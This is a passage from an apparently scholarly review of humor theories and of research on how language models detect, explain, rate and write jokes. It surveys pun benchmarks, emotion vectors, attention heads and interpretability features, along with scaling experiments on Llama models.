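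| 3 | A man's sexual contact with a kitten that purrs, or whines | 36 | 61% and 28% |
| 4 | A church raffles off an SUV, read by people who don't attend church, or do | 39 | 92% and 62% |
| 5 | A man has sex with a dead chicken, read after plotting points far apart, or close together | 40 | 73% and 39% |

In the second study, a research assistant watched the participants for smiles and laughter. The participants then said whether they could see the son's behavior as wrong and whether they could see it as acceptable. Of those who could see it both ways, 44% had shown amusement, compared with 13% of the others. This supports the condition that both judgments occur together. McGraw and Warren call their three conditions jointly sufficient, but more than half of the people who could see the behavior both ways showed no amusement. Some of them may have been amused without smiling or laughing.

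The usual complaint is that "violation" can stretch to cover anything funny, and the studies provide examples. In the first study, the story that made the most people laugh (62%) was about a pork company that hires a rabbi as its spokesperson. Only 12% both laughed and considered it immoral, so half the participants laughed at something they did not judge wrong. One could answer that the company broke a social norm instead of a moral one. In the fourth study, a credit union's raffle of the same SUV, meant to contain no violation, amused 56% of readers. McGraw and Warren suspect that these readers were thinking of a sexual meaning of the brand name, Hummer. That would make the raffle an unintended benign violation, but a similar explanation can be found for almost any result.

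Some of the experiments could have gone against the theory, as its defenders can point out. In the kitten story, 72% of readers called the man's behavior wrong and 94% were disgusted, whether the kitten purred or whined. Only the harm differed, and amusement changed as predicted. The design is good, but the sample was tiny. One version amused eleven of eighteen people and the other amused five of eighteen. If one of the eleven had answered differently, the result would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The design also tests only the benign half of the theory and gives no independent way of deciding what counts as a violation.

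McGraw and Warren say that a pun breaks a convention of language but is correct on another interpretation of a word. In the iPhone joke, the broken convention would be that a word has one meaning at a time. But the joke also describes a violent attack, which is harmless because phones can't hit anyone. A researcher would have to look for different things inside a model to find these two violations, and the theory doesn't specify which one makes the joke funny.

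### Who is laughing, and at whom

The oldest theories hold that laughter depends more on people than on the text. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the seventeenth century that we laugh from "sudden glory" when we compare ourselves with somebody worse off. The psychologists Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor later turned this into a prediction that people laugh harder at a victim they dislike than at one they like. If so, people who dislike Apple should find the iPhone joke slightly funnier. Replacing "iPhone" with the name of a rival phone would leave the two scripts and the pun on "battery" unchanged, but might change who laughs.

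Superiority can't explain all humor, since many puns have no victim. A broader version treats laughter as a sign of belonging. In *How Humor Works*, a blog post addressed partly to language models, the programmer Bram Cohen argues that a joke defines an in-group, an out-group or both, and becomes funnier as the in-group gets narrower. He thinks explaining a joke ruins it because everybody within earshot then belongs to the in-group. He offers no data, and an explanation would also ruin a joke by removing the surprise. His claim about narrow in-groups fits badly with one of his own examples, Willie Sutton's supposed answer that he robbed banks because the money was there. Cohen attributes that joke's popularity to the universal need for money.

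Better evidence for a social function comes from ordinary conversation. Greengross and Mankoff report that Robert Provine recorded what students on a college campus laughed at and found that most of the remarks were as banal as "I'll see you guys later". Such remarks contain no joke for an analysis of scripts or false beliefs to explain. Greengross and Mankoff regard this laughter largely as bonding between friends. They also note that people laugh out loud in a comedy club at jokes that didn't make them laugh in print. Laughter is therefore an unreliable measure of how funny a text is, and a theory that explains laughter may not explain jokes.

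A joke's target affects at least the humor scores that language models give it. *Engagement Undermines Safety* (Dogra, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) examined humor generated by six models and found that jokes with stereotypes or toxic content received mean humor scores 10% to 21% higher than other jokes. Harmful continuations scored higher even when the setup was neutral and fixed. Stereotyped jokes appeared 11% to 28% more often among those that a model-based measure marked as funny. In a separate satire task, stereotypes appeared up to 10% more often among the texts that people found funny. People thus show the preference too, though it looks weaker in them.

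Superiority theory predicts this result because a stereotype gives people someone to look down on. Benign violation theory also predicts it, provided that the raters don't feel threatened. A simpler explanation may be that the models learned from the internet that jokes and stereotypes often occur together, and give high scores to whatever resembles a typical joke. Separating these explanations would require varying the audience as well as the joke. Theories based on surprise have more trouble explaining the result, because Dogra and colleagues found that harmful punchlines were sometimes more expected than harmless ones, as one might expect of familiar associations like stereotypes. Something other than low probability must therefore have raised the scores.

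### Getting a joke and enjoying it

Brain research suggests that understanding a joke and enjoying it are at least partly separate, so a language model might understand humor even though funniness depends so much on feelings and company. In a study published in 2001, Vinod Goel and Raymond Dolan scanned people's brains while they listened to puns and to jokes that relied on meaning, and asked them whether each was amusing. The two kinds of joke engaged different regions. For both kinds, amusement was associated with activity in the medial ventral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in reward.

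The clinical review *Addressing Evidence Linking Secondary Alexithymia to Aberrant Humor Processing* describes the same division. Puns activate areas that process sound, and jokes about meaning activate areas in the temporal lobes that process the meaning of words. A later scanning study, *Temporo-parietal and fronto-parietal lobe contributions to theory of mind and executive control*, compared jokes based on ambiguity, exaggeration and an inference the listener has to make. All three types activated one frontal region that the researchers associate with switching scripts and another they associate with amusement. Some researchers also treat laughter as a third component, as *Neural Correlates of Sex/Gender Differences in Humor Processing for Different Joke Types* does. That would fit Provine's students, who laughed without any joke.

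These studies show that different areas are active, which does not prove that either process can happen without the other. The researchers also infer what a region is doing partly from earlier studies, and reward areas respond to many things besides jokes. In *Verification of the Four-Stage Model of Humor Processing*, Chan and Chou found more activity in the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex when people read humorous sentences than when they read garden-path sentences. A garden-path sentence, such as "The old man the boat", leads readers to a wrong analysis that they then have to correct. It seems to meet all five conditions in *Inside Jokes*, yet few people find it funny, so amusement must involve more than correcting a mistake.

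A language model only needs to understand a joke to explain it. People often explain jokes that bore or offend them. To rate jokes or choose the best of several, the model also has to predict how people will react. It needs some representation of amusement to do this, but it doesn't need to be amused. Understanding and amusement are harder to separate if McGraw and Warren are right, because a full explanation of the story about the ashes includes the judgment that nobody was hurt.

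### Is there a vector for amusement?

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) describes representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that might serve this purpose. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, each about a character who feels the emotion, without using the word. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories, starting from the 50th token, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed directions that also vary in neutral text, which left one "emotion vector" for each word.

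"Amused" and "playful" are both on the list, but the most detailed results concern other emotions. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and Sofroniew and colleagues used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Emotion vectors can therefore affect what the model does, but this experiment tested preferences between activities, so it doesn't show whether the "amused" vector affects the model's judgment of jokes.

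Similar vectors exist in open models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used the same 171 words with two small models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. In both, the main direction along which the vectors differ correlates with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, peaking at 0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.81 in Claude. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 in a version of Gemma 2 that had not been trained as an assistant. Because amusement is only one of the 171 words in all of these results, the correlations would hardly change if the "amused" vector were meaningless.

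*World Properties without World Models* (2026) raises a doubt about what the emotion vectors represent. It repeated the story procedure with static word vectors, which ignore context, and found that their averages could also be used to decode emotions from stories that never name them. A story about a desperate man contains words like "arrested", and these alone point to desperation. The critique doesn't explain the steering results. It also doesn't easily explain why Claude's "terrified" vector became more active in later layers when Sofroniew and colleagues changed a dose of Tylenol from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams without changing any other words.

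Jokes would be a good way to settle this doubt for amusement. "Dangerous", "arrested" and "charged" are grim words, so they would be unlikely to explain an "amused" vector that became active at the end of the iPhone joke. A researcher should also check the tokens after "battery", because Hollowell found that at least 52% of the vectors were most active on tokens that carry no concept. If the joke is part of a conversation, an "amused" vector that is active just before the reply might mean only that the model is about to answer cheerfully. In Claude, the emotion vectors at that point predict the tone of the reply better than those at the end of the user's message do.

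The vectors come from stories about amused characters, which are different from amusing texts. In the iPhone joke, for example, nobody laughs. The vector would be evidence of a humor judgment only if it responded to good jokes without amused characters and did not respond to bad ones.

### Beliefs, judgments and audiences as activations

If *Inside Jokes* is right, a model that understands Wright's joke should commit to reading "heights" as high places, expect a remark about something like ladders or cliffs, and then suppress that reading from "widths" onwards. The theory also requires a signal that the earlier belief was mistaken, and this signal should lead the model to judge Wright's joke funny, but not the sentence "The old man the boat".

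To test the belief-correction theory on the iPhone joke, a researcher would have to name the false belief before looking inside the model. If the model explained the joke correctly while keeping every earlier reading active, that would count against the theory, unless its defenders could then propose a different false belief. Giving up a refuted assumption would not be a new mechanism in Yudkowsky's sense, because symbolic AI had truth maintenance systems by the late 1970s. These programs recorded which assumptions each belief rested on and withdrew the belief when an assumption failed.

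Benign violation theory predicts two signals, one for something being wrong and one for it being harmless. A single scale from bad to good would not be enough, because a harmless outrage and a dull errand might both score in the middle. In the kitten study, 56% of those who read the harmless version felt both disgusted and amused, so a model that represents such reactions might have its disgust and amusement vectors active at the same time. To keep the definition of "violation" from expanding to fit every joke, researchers could train the probes on serious texts about wrong and harmful acts before applying them to jokes.

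McGraw and Warren's stories come in pairs that differ in a few words, so they suit activation patching. Copying the harmlessness signal from the purring version into the whining one should raise the model's funniness rating while the violation signal stays the same. Removing either signal from the purring version should lower the rating. A model trained to avoid offensive content might refuse to call either version funny, so the church raffle story would be a safer first test.

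According to social theories of humor, understanding a joke requires a representation of its audience. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues, who found that models already represent a user's age, gender and social status, and that changing these representations changes the replies. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) notes that Claude also keeps separate representations of the speaker's emotions and the other person's. A model would need similarly separate representations of the teller and the listener to understand a joke.

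To test whether a model uses such a representation for humor, researchers could ask it to rate the iPhone joke for a room of Apple employees and for a room of their competitors, then swap the audience representations between the two runs. If the model uses them, the ratings should swap too. A general change in politeness could have the same effect, so researchers could repeat the test with a joke about a toaster as a control, where the swap should matter less. If the model's explanation of the pun stayed the same, the model would be using the audience representation to predict enjoyment, not to understand the joke.

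## Do language models understand jokes or recognise familiar ones?

The experiments proposed so far assume that a language model works out why a joke is funny. But a model may have read the iPhone joke many times, often near words like "pun", and learned only which comments go with it. Researchers who examined such a model's internals would find a memory of that joke and no general mechanism for humor. Testing the model on new jokes, and on familiar jokes altered so that they no longer work, can help to distinguish these possibilities. A model that understands puns should get the new jokes and reject the altered ones, while a model that only recognises familiar puns should miss many of the new jokes and accept the altered ones.

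### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Jentzsch and Kersting asked a GPT-3.5-based version of ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in January 2023. It produced 1,008 jokes, and more than 90% were versions of the same 25. Four jokes made up about half the total, and the most common was about a scarecrow who won an award for being "outstanding in his field". All 25 were easy to find online.

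Repeating jokes is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand them, since most people also retell jokes instead of inventing them. ChatGPT's attempts at new jokes are better evidence. In one existing joke, a man puts his watch in the blender to make time fly, and in another, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. ChatGPT combined them into a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly. The result has the form of a joke but loses the connection between watches and time. ChatGPT correctly explained 23 of the 25 jokes it repeated most, but it also explained one of its own failed jokes, about a cookie that goes to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized", as a pun on "categorized".

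Jentzsch and Kersting then removed one element of the jokes at a time. When they took out the wordplay but kept the silly topic and the question-and-answer form, ChatGPT still classified about half the texts as jokes. The share was also about half when they kept the wordplay but rewrote each joke as a single statement, so the form apparently affected its answers about as much as the pun did.

### Puns with the pun taken out

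*Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) applied similar controls to seven newer models: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Mistral 3 and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Average accuracy on existing collections of puns and non-puns was above 0.83.

A high score on such a collection doesn't require much understanding. RoBERTa, an older and far smaller language model, reached 92.5% on the main collection after training on part of it, while GPT-4o's best result was 93.0%. These are F1 scores, which combine the share of puns a model finds with the share of its "pun" answers that are right. Zangari and Marcuzzo then gathered 128 more puns, some of them their own, and wrote a non-pun version of each. On this set RoBERTa fell to 64.0%, slightly below the 66.7% that a program would get by always answering "pun". GPT-4o scored 86.9%, so some of what it had learned carried over to less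 familiar puns.

RoBERTa probably relied on stock phrases. The main collection contains many puns like "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest", and 171 of the 173 test items with one of six such patterns were puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo built a set of 1,200 texts that all had one of these patterns, but only half were puns. Accuracy fell by 15% on this set. DeepSeek-R1 still found 98.3% of the puns, but about 30% of the texts it called puns were not puns.

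The hardest test used 200 puns, with the pun word replaced in four ways. One of the originals is "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which works because dragons belong in fairy tales and "dragon" sounds like "drag on".

| Replacement for "dragon" | Type of replacement | What the sentence loses |
|---|---|---|
| wyvern | Synonym of the pun word | The sound of "drag on" |
| prolong | Synonym of the hidden phrase | The fairy-tale creature |
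| brag gone | Similar sound | The creature, and any clear meaning |
| tick | Random word | Both the creature and the sound |

A wyvern is a kind of dragon, so it still suits fairy tales, but it doesn't sound like anything tales might tend to do. The reader is left with one script and a sentence that makes no sense.

On this set, which also contained the original puns and 100 random sentences, accuracy fell by 50%. GPT-4o did best overall, but rejected only 33% of the similar-sounding replacements and 59% of those like "prolong". Five native English speakers examined 80 of its wrong answers. In 66, GPT-4o had relied on a meaning the sentence did not support, and in 50 it had paired words that don't sound enough alike for a pun. This is the best evidence that the models recognise familiar jokes, because they often found a pun in text that only resembled one.

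The size of the drop partly reflects the mix of texts. Only 200 of the 1,100 are puns, so a model that accepted all the originals and altered versions but rejected the random sentences would score 27%. A wrong "yes" is also hard to interpret. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that models repair the pun, as a person might if they took "brag gone" for a misprint. A model could do this from memory or by working out what would fit. Some altered puns may also still work. If "assault" replaces "battery" in the iPhone joke, "charged" can still refer to both a police charge and charging from a socket.

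### Having to name both words

Asking a model to point out the two meanings removes some of this uncertainty. *I See What You Did There* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with 445 puns that combine a picture and a caption. In one, two pears hold hands above the words "We make a great pear". The researchers also made 890 spoiled versions, such as one with apples in both the picture and the caption. They generated the pictures for the test, so the models could not have memorised them, although the pun on "pear" and "pair" may be familiar.

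In one condition, the models only had to say whether each item was a pun. In another, they also had to explain it and name the pun word, the word it plays on and both meanings. The results below are for puns on two words that sound the same. Hits are puns the model called puns, and false alarms are spoiled versions it also called puns.

| Model | Hits, yes or no | False alarms, yes or no | Hits, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation |
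|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93% | 62% | 79% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 67% | 84% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 73% | 97% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 87% | 97% | 65% |

Having to explain might simply make a model more reluctant to say yes. Psychologists separate that reluctance from the ability to tell two groups apart with the measure

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that the model cannot tell puns from spoiled puns at all. Calculated from these figures, d′ rises from 1.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.1, from 1.4 to 2.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.8 to 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models therefore became better at telling the two apart as well as more cautious. They have some ability to check whether a pun works, and a yes-or-no question doesn't make them use all of it.

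The wording of the question can affect weaker models' answers more than whether the item is a pun. When Xu and colleagues asked whether an item was *not* a pun, the share of puns identified fell by 92 percentage points for LLaVA-v1.6 and by 3 points for GPT-5.1.

The explanations were less impressive. A language model judge preferred the reference explanation to GPT-5.1's in about 90% of cases. But GPT-4o had written the references while creating the puns, so it already knew the intended meanings.

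### Explaining puns, Reddit jokes and the news

Puns are unusually simple jokes. For *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025) collected 600 jokes in four equal groups: homographic puns, heterographic puns, popular Reddit jokes that need only general knowledge, and topical Reddit jokes that need knowledge of particular people or events. They had eight models explain every joke, with a larger and a smaller version of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5, Llama 3.1 and distilled DeepSeek-R1. An explanation passed if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both accuracy and completeness. One of the researchers graded all 4,800 explanations. Two students regraded 320 of them, and their verdicts matched the researcher's 80.5% of the time.

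GPT-4o gave the best explanations. The larger models' odds of passing were about 5.5 times those of the smaller ones. Homographic puns were the easiest for nearly every model, heterographic puns were harder, and both groups of Reddit jokes were harder still.

This order of difficulty is evidence against pure recognition. Loakman and colleagues think the models had probably seen most of the jokes in training, but far fewer explanations of them. The Reddit jokes were among the most popular on the site, so they should have been easy if having seen a joke were enough. The difficulty seems to depend more on what the listener has to supply than on whether the model has seen the joke. For a heterographic pun, that includes a second word, which the model has to find by sound even though it has learned mostly from spelling. Thaniserikaran and Harikrishnan report in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop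 on Computational Humor (CHum 2026)* that giving models phonetic cues improves their detection of puns.

Models still have difficulty with sound when they are given audio. *Words at Play* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten audio models on spoken puns. The models inferred the hidden word much better when it sounded identical to the pun word than when it only sounded similar. Most of them also tended to miss puns rather than identify puns where there were none, so not all models are biased towards answering "yes".

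To explain a topical joke, a model has to recall an event without being told which one. One joke is that the detergent brand Tide could afford a Super Bowl advertisement because of its sales in the teenage snack food market. It alludes to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat laundry pods. The large versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 made the connection, but their smaller versions did not. GPT-4o Mini, for example, explained that teenagers are messy eaters and therefore need more detergent.

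The jokes dated from 2008 to 2019 and the models' training data ran to at least 2023, so the data probably covered the events. The smaller models either hadn't retained the information or couldn't retrieve it from the hint. But missing knowledge of the news can't be the main reason Reddit jokes were hard, because the odds of a good explanation were about 44% lower for topical jokes and about 40% lower for other Reddit jokes, apparently compared with heterographic puns.

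### New Yorker captions

In 2023, Jack Hessel and colleagues introduced a set of humor tests based on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. In the matching task, a model chooses which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. In the ranking task, it chooses the better of two captions for the same cartoon. Vural and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL models to look for an incongruity and its resolution, and compared these models with other models and with people.

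| | Matching | Ranking | Top-10 caption or one ranked about 1,000th |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert captionist | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 21 non-experts | 53% | 66% | 55% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 83% | 63% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before training | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B after training | 69% | 76% | 63% |

Matching captions to cartoons may require little understanding of humor. In one cartoon, a giant amoeba occupies an airplane seat, and the correct caption is a complaint that he should have bought two seats even if he is single-celled. None of the other four options mentions planes or microbes, so a model could find the answer by topic alone. The ranking task rules out this shortcut because both captions suit the cartoon. On that task, o3 did slightly worse than the non-experts, and no untrained model outperformed them.

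Much of the gain from training may come from practice on the task. In Vural and colleagues' test on the 7-billion-weight model, adding only worked examples of humor reasoning raised matching from 43% to 47%, while adding only the final stage, which rewards correct answers and well-grounded reasoning, raised it to 57%. Ranking rose from 55% to 57% with the examples, to 59% with the rewards and to 64% with the full procedure. Vural and colleagues nevertheless call the worked examples the main source of improvement.

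On a different set of two-panel cartoons, which the model had not trained on, its accuracy at choosing a title rose from 29% to 63%. This is better evidence that it learned something general. But when choosing between captions that the crowd had ranked around 30th and around 300th, the trained 72-billion-weight model got 51%, about the same as guessing. The expert got only 40%, so this comparison may depend mostly on the crowd's taste.

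### Writing a joke nobody has told

Memorised jokes help a model less when it has to write a joke about recent news. In 2026, SemEval, a series of language technology competitions, had systems write jokes in English, Spanish or Chinese, either about a given headline or containing two given words. People online chose the funnier joke from each pair, and the organisers converted these choices into Elo ratings.

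Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the organisers had entered as a simple baseline, received the highest English rating, 1081, in a statistical tie with eight other systems. *RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these systems, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to plan each joke around two opposed scripts and a benign violation, write twelve versions, criticise them and pick one. It scored 1045 in English, which implies that Gemini would win about 55% of direct comparisons. In Spanish it scored 1182 to Gemini's 1140, also a statistical tie. Explicitly using humor theory therefore had no clear advantage over asking a strong model directly. The ratings compare the systems with each other, so they don't show whether the jokes were as good as a person's. In another study in the 2026 workshop proceedings, raters found no significant difference between the insults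 in human-written and AI-generated comedy roasts.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, argue that models can write good jokes but can't tell which ones people will like. Their system generated 50 candidates per prompt with Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and shared first rank in English with a rating of 1041. When they asked a language model which of two jokes was better, it agreed with people 41%, 32% and 37% of the time on three collections. These figures are oddly low, since random guessing would get 50%. Perhaps the model tended to pick the jokes people liked less, or some of its answers were unusable.

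The researchers got much better results by having a model compare the jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and exaggeration, and learning from human choices how much weight to give each feature. This method agreed with people 83%, 64% and 77% of the time. But weights learned from Reddit votes predicted choices on the researchers' own joke-rating site only 51% of the time, so much of what the method had learned was specific to one audience's taste. The careful selection also gave no clear advantage over plain Gemini, which suggests that selection was not the main obstacle. In the ratings listed by Šuppa and colleagues, the system was rated below Gemini in English and Spanish, and above it only in Chinese, where the two were statistically tied.

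Another test supports using language models as judges, provided they have to analyse the jokes. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B compare jokes by nine models and name the humor mechanisms and weaknesses behind each decision. On the English SemEval prompts, GPT-5 won 84% of its comparisons, Kimi K2 68% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 63%. HumorGen-7B, which Ajayi and Mitra trained, won 60%, while Llama's own jokes won only 22%.

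Three people also rated 90 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.42, and including Llama's choices gave 0.43. So Llama agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, though 90 pairs is a small sample. Ajayi and Mitra had also discarded several judging methods that gave unstable or biased results, so their success doesn't extend to language-model judges in general.

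### Choosing the funniest card

The newest models in these tests had the most trouble predicting what people find funny. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,947 rounds of the party game Cards Against Humanity, in which a player picks the funniest of ten cards to complete a prompt. The models chose the same card as the player between 13% and 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, followed by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, then DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2. Random choice would match the player 10% of the time, and a rule that always picked the most popular card, without reading the prompt, matched 19% of the time.

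The models agreed with each other more often, between 21% and 45% of the time, partly because they shared preferences unrelated to the joke. A simple statistical model that used only the cards' topics and their positions in the list predicted 36% of Grok's choices and 17% of GPT's. DeepSeek clearly favoured the third card.

The models may have understood the cards despite these results. Each round records one player's choice, and nobody measured how often two players would agree. Even a program trained on the human choices scored only 20%. But if a rule that ignores the prompt beats every model, researchers have little reason to expect that a mechanism for judging jokes produced the models' choices.

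### An ability worth taking apart

The ability to explain a pun and reject a spoiled version of it is the best candidate for decomposition. GPT-5.1's results are hard to explain as recognition of familiar wording, because the spoiled versions kept most of that wording. The original and spoiled versions also form pairs that differ in little besides the pun, as activation patching requires. Judgments of funniness are a poor target for now because they vary with the audience and often depend on the order of the options. Models can write jokes about new headlines, but this combines so many abilities that puns are a better starting point.

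Researchers outside OpenAI can't examine GPT-5.1's internals, and the open models, which they can examine, did worse in the same test. Even when it had to explain its answers, Qwen3-VL-30B accepted 79% of the spoiled puns based on sound. The models did considerably better with a prompt that made them check the picture, quote the exact word from the caption and then test the link between the two. With this prompt, the 8-billion-weight reasoning version of Qwen3-VL, which is small enough to study in detail, accepted 98% of the puns and 22% of the spoiled versions.

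Its success on pictures with captions doesn't guarantee success on written jokes, so a researcher should first test the chosen model on text. The model should be able to name both meanings of "battery" in the iPhone joke. It should find no pun in "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and accused of assault", which removes the double meanings of both "charged" and "battery". A model that invents a pun there would be a poor choice for studying the mechanism.

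## What has been found inside models as they read jokes

Correct answers about puns show that a model computes something useful, but they don't reveal what that is. Most of the evidence from inside models is correlational, meaning that an activation accompanies a joke but nobody has changed the activation to see whether the model uses it. The causal evidence mostly concerns ambiguous sentences that aren't funny.

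### The laughing head

*Laughing Heads*, a 2021 paper by Peyrard, Borges and colleagues, examined BERT, a small transformer that classifies text instead of writing it. BERT's vector for a word can draw on later words as well as earlier ones. The paper used headlines from Unfun.me, an online game in which players make the smallest edit that turns a satirical headline into one that other players take for real news. For example, replacing "jail" with "museum" makes "City opens new art jail" serious. The game produced 23,113 pairs of satirical and edited headlines.

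Peyrard and colleagues trained BERT to label single headlines as funny or serious, without showing it the pairs or telling it which word a player had changed. One of its 144 attention heads, the sixth in layer 10, nevertheless came to attend strongly to that word in funny headlines. It did not do the same for the replacement word in the serious versions. The researchers compared several ways of guessing the funny word:

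| Guess | Correct |
|---|---|
| The word that head 10-6 attends to most | 37% |
| The last word | 12% |
| The rightmost word of the type that players edit most | 11% |
| The word to which GPT-2 gives the lowest probability | 10% |
| A random word | 8% |

One of the head's successes was "Lutheran minister arrested on charges of boring young children", where the funny word is presumably "boring".

The result counts against the simplest theory based on surprise, since the least probable word was seldom the funny one. Surprise does seem to play a part, because the head still responded 60% as strongly when the researchers replaced the funny word with a random one. Surprise was also more useful for comparing two versions of a headline than for judging one alone. Picking the version to which GPT-2 assigned a lower probability identified the funny one 70% of the time, compared with 77% for a BERT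 trained on pairs. For single headlines, a probability cutoff was right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The evidence about the head is correlational, because the researchers never switched it off. They did run a causal test on the words, hiding one word of the headline at a time. Hiding the funny word changed BERT's classification from funny to serious 24% of the time, compared with 13% for other words. This shows that the classification depended on that word, but not that it depended on the head. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, reached the same accuracy without developing such a head, so the task doesn't require one. Both models were only about 65% accurate, where guessing would give 50%, so neither had much understanding of satire to explain.

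The "funny word" is also partly the player's choice. A player could spoil the iPhone joke by replacing either "battery" with "assault" or "iPhone" with "burglar", and a head that attended to the word the player left unchanged would count as wrong. On Raskin's theory, the joke depends on the relation between the words. A head that marks one of them could help find that relation but could not represent it alone. Peyrard and colleagues sorted 254 of the pairs by opposition, such as obscene against decent. The BERT trained on pairs identified the funny headline in 99% of the obscene pairs but only 72% of those that contrast good and bad intentions. But these categories describe the headlines, and nobody looked for the oppositions in the model's activations.

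### Features with "humor" in their labels

Researchers have already used sparse autoencoders to extract and label many thousands of features, which seems to offer a shortcut to finding those involved in reading jokes. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues these features, lists one from the middle of GPT-2 that GPT-3.5 labelled "puns or wordplay in text". GPT-4o-mini labelled the same feature as instances of the word "pun" or variations of it.

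Neuronpedia also shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. The top ones are "isher", "ishers", "ting", "ters" and "ter", with "cheon" and "ishment" a little lower. Added to "pun", these form words such as "punisher", "punting", "punter", "puncheon" and "punishment". The feature therefore seems to respond to the letters "pun" and help predict the rest of the word, which has nothing to do with jokes.

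A second GPT-2 feature, which Neuronpedia lists as "puns in text", cannot detect puns. It belongs to the residual stream before the first layer, where no attention head has yet moved information between tokens, so the vector depends only on the token and its position. The vector for "battery" would be the same in the iPhone joke as in a police report with the word in the same position.

Other labels are more accurate. On Neuronpedia, a feature in Google's Gemma is labeled "references to humor and comedic elements" and promotes words like "joke", "humor", "comedy" and "funny". The site also lists a feature in a late layer of Llama 3.1-8B that promotes "humor", "laughs" and "satire", and one in GPT-2 for words related to humor or jokes. These features appear to track talk about jokes. A review of a comedy club would contain plenty of such talk even if it had no jokes in it, and the iPhone joke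 contains none. A programmer could detect most of this talk with a list of keywords.

A feature that promotes words like "funny" might still recognise jokes, since people often comment on a joke after hearing it. The Llama feature is active on 1.2% of tokens, about nine times the Gemma feature's rate, and may respond to more than words about comedy. Researchers could test it on puns and spoiled puns that never mention humor. If it responded only to the working puns, it might correspond to Raskin's joking mode or to a judgment that the text is funny. They would then have to ablate it to see whether the model uses it.

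Even a feature that passed both tests would explain little about how the model understands a joke, because it would activate only after other components had found the two meanings and connected them. Those components are the mechanism that humor theories are supposed to describe. The "amused" vector in Claude has the same limitation, even if it responds to good jokes.

### Five Llama models and fifty hidden puns

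David Bau, who teaches the Northeastern course, wanted a model that clearly understands puns before he looked for the mechanism. In a February 3 lecture, Bau (2026) described how he made the 205 unfinished puns that Neural Mechanics gave to five Llama models. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT wrote about a thousand candidates, most of them bad, such as one about a farmer who woke up early every morning "because he had to make hay". The three models then explained each other's jokes and rated them from 0 to 10, and Claude tried to repair those that scored below 7. This left Bau with about a hundred good puns and another hundred he had to fix by hand.

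Each Llama model completed every pun 21 times. In 24 of the puns, the funny word is nearly the only sensible ending. In one, an arctic navigator who was great at parties knew how to break the "ice", and a model can write that word without detecting the joke. On another 42, the models gave different results, mostly depending on their size. The models nearly always gave literal endings to 88 puns, where the literal word is a natural fit. In one of these, a tailor won his court case because he had an excellent "suit", but every model wrote "lawyer".

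Bau saw that the higher scores of the larger models proved little, because those models might simply have read more jokes. This was his reason for the second test, which put two completed jokes before each of 50 hidden puns. In the punning version of the iPhone prompt, a dieter goes to the paint store to get "thinner" and the wedding of two antennas has excellent "reception". The project's page *Experiments* gives the results for all five models:

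| Model | Pun after literal endings | Pun after punning endings | Change in points | Literal word after literal endings | Literal word after punning endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0% | 2% | +2 | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 8% | 10% | +2 | 74% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 14% | 52% | +38 | 74% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 14% | 50% | +36 | 74% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 22% | 64% | +42 | 70% | 26% |

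For the two smallest models, the change was one joke out of 50. The three largest found 18 to 21 more puns, far too many to explain by luck on one or two jokes.

Neural Mechanics describes a "phase transition" between 8 and 70 billion weights. The experiment can't show how sudden the change is, because it included no model between those sizes. It also recorded only each model's most probable answer. The punning jokes might have made "battery" ten times as probable in the 8B model, but the model would still have written "assault" if that word was still more probable. Comparing the probabilities of the two words would show whether the smaller models are as insensitive to context as they seem.

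### Pun awareness or imitation?

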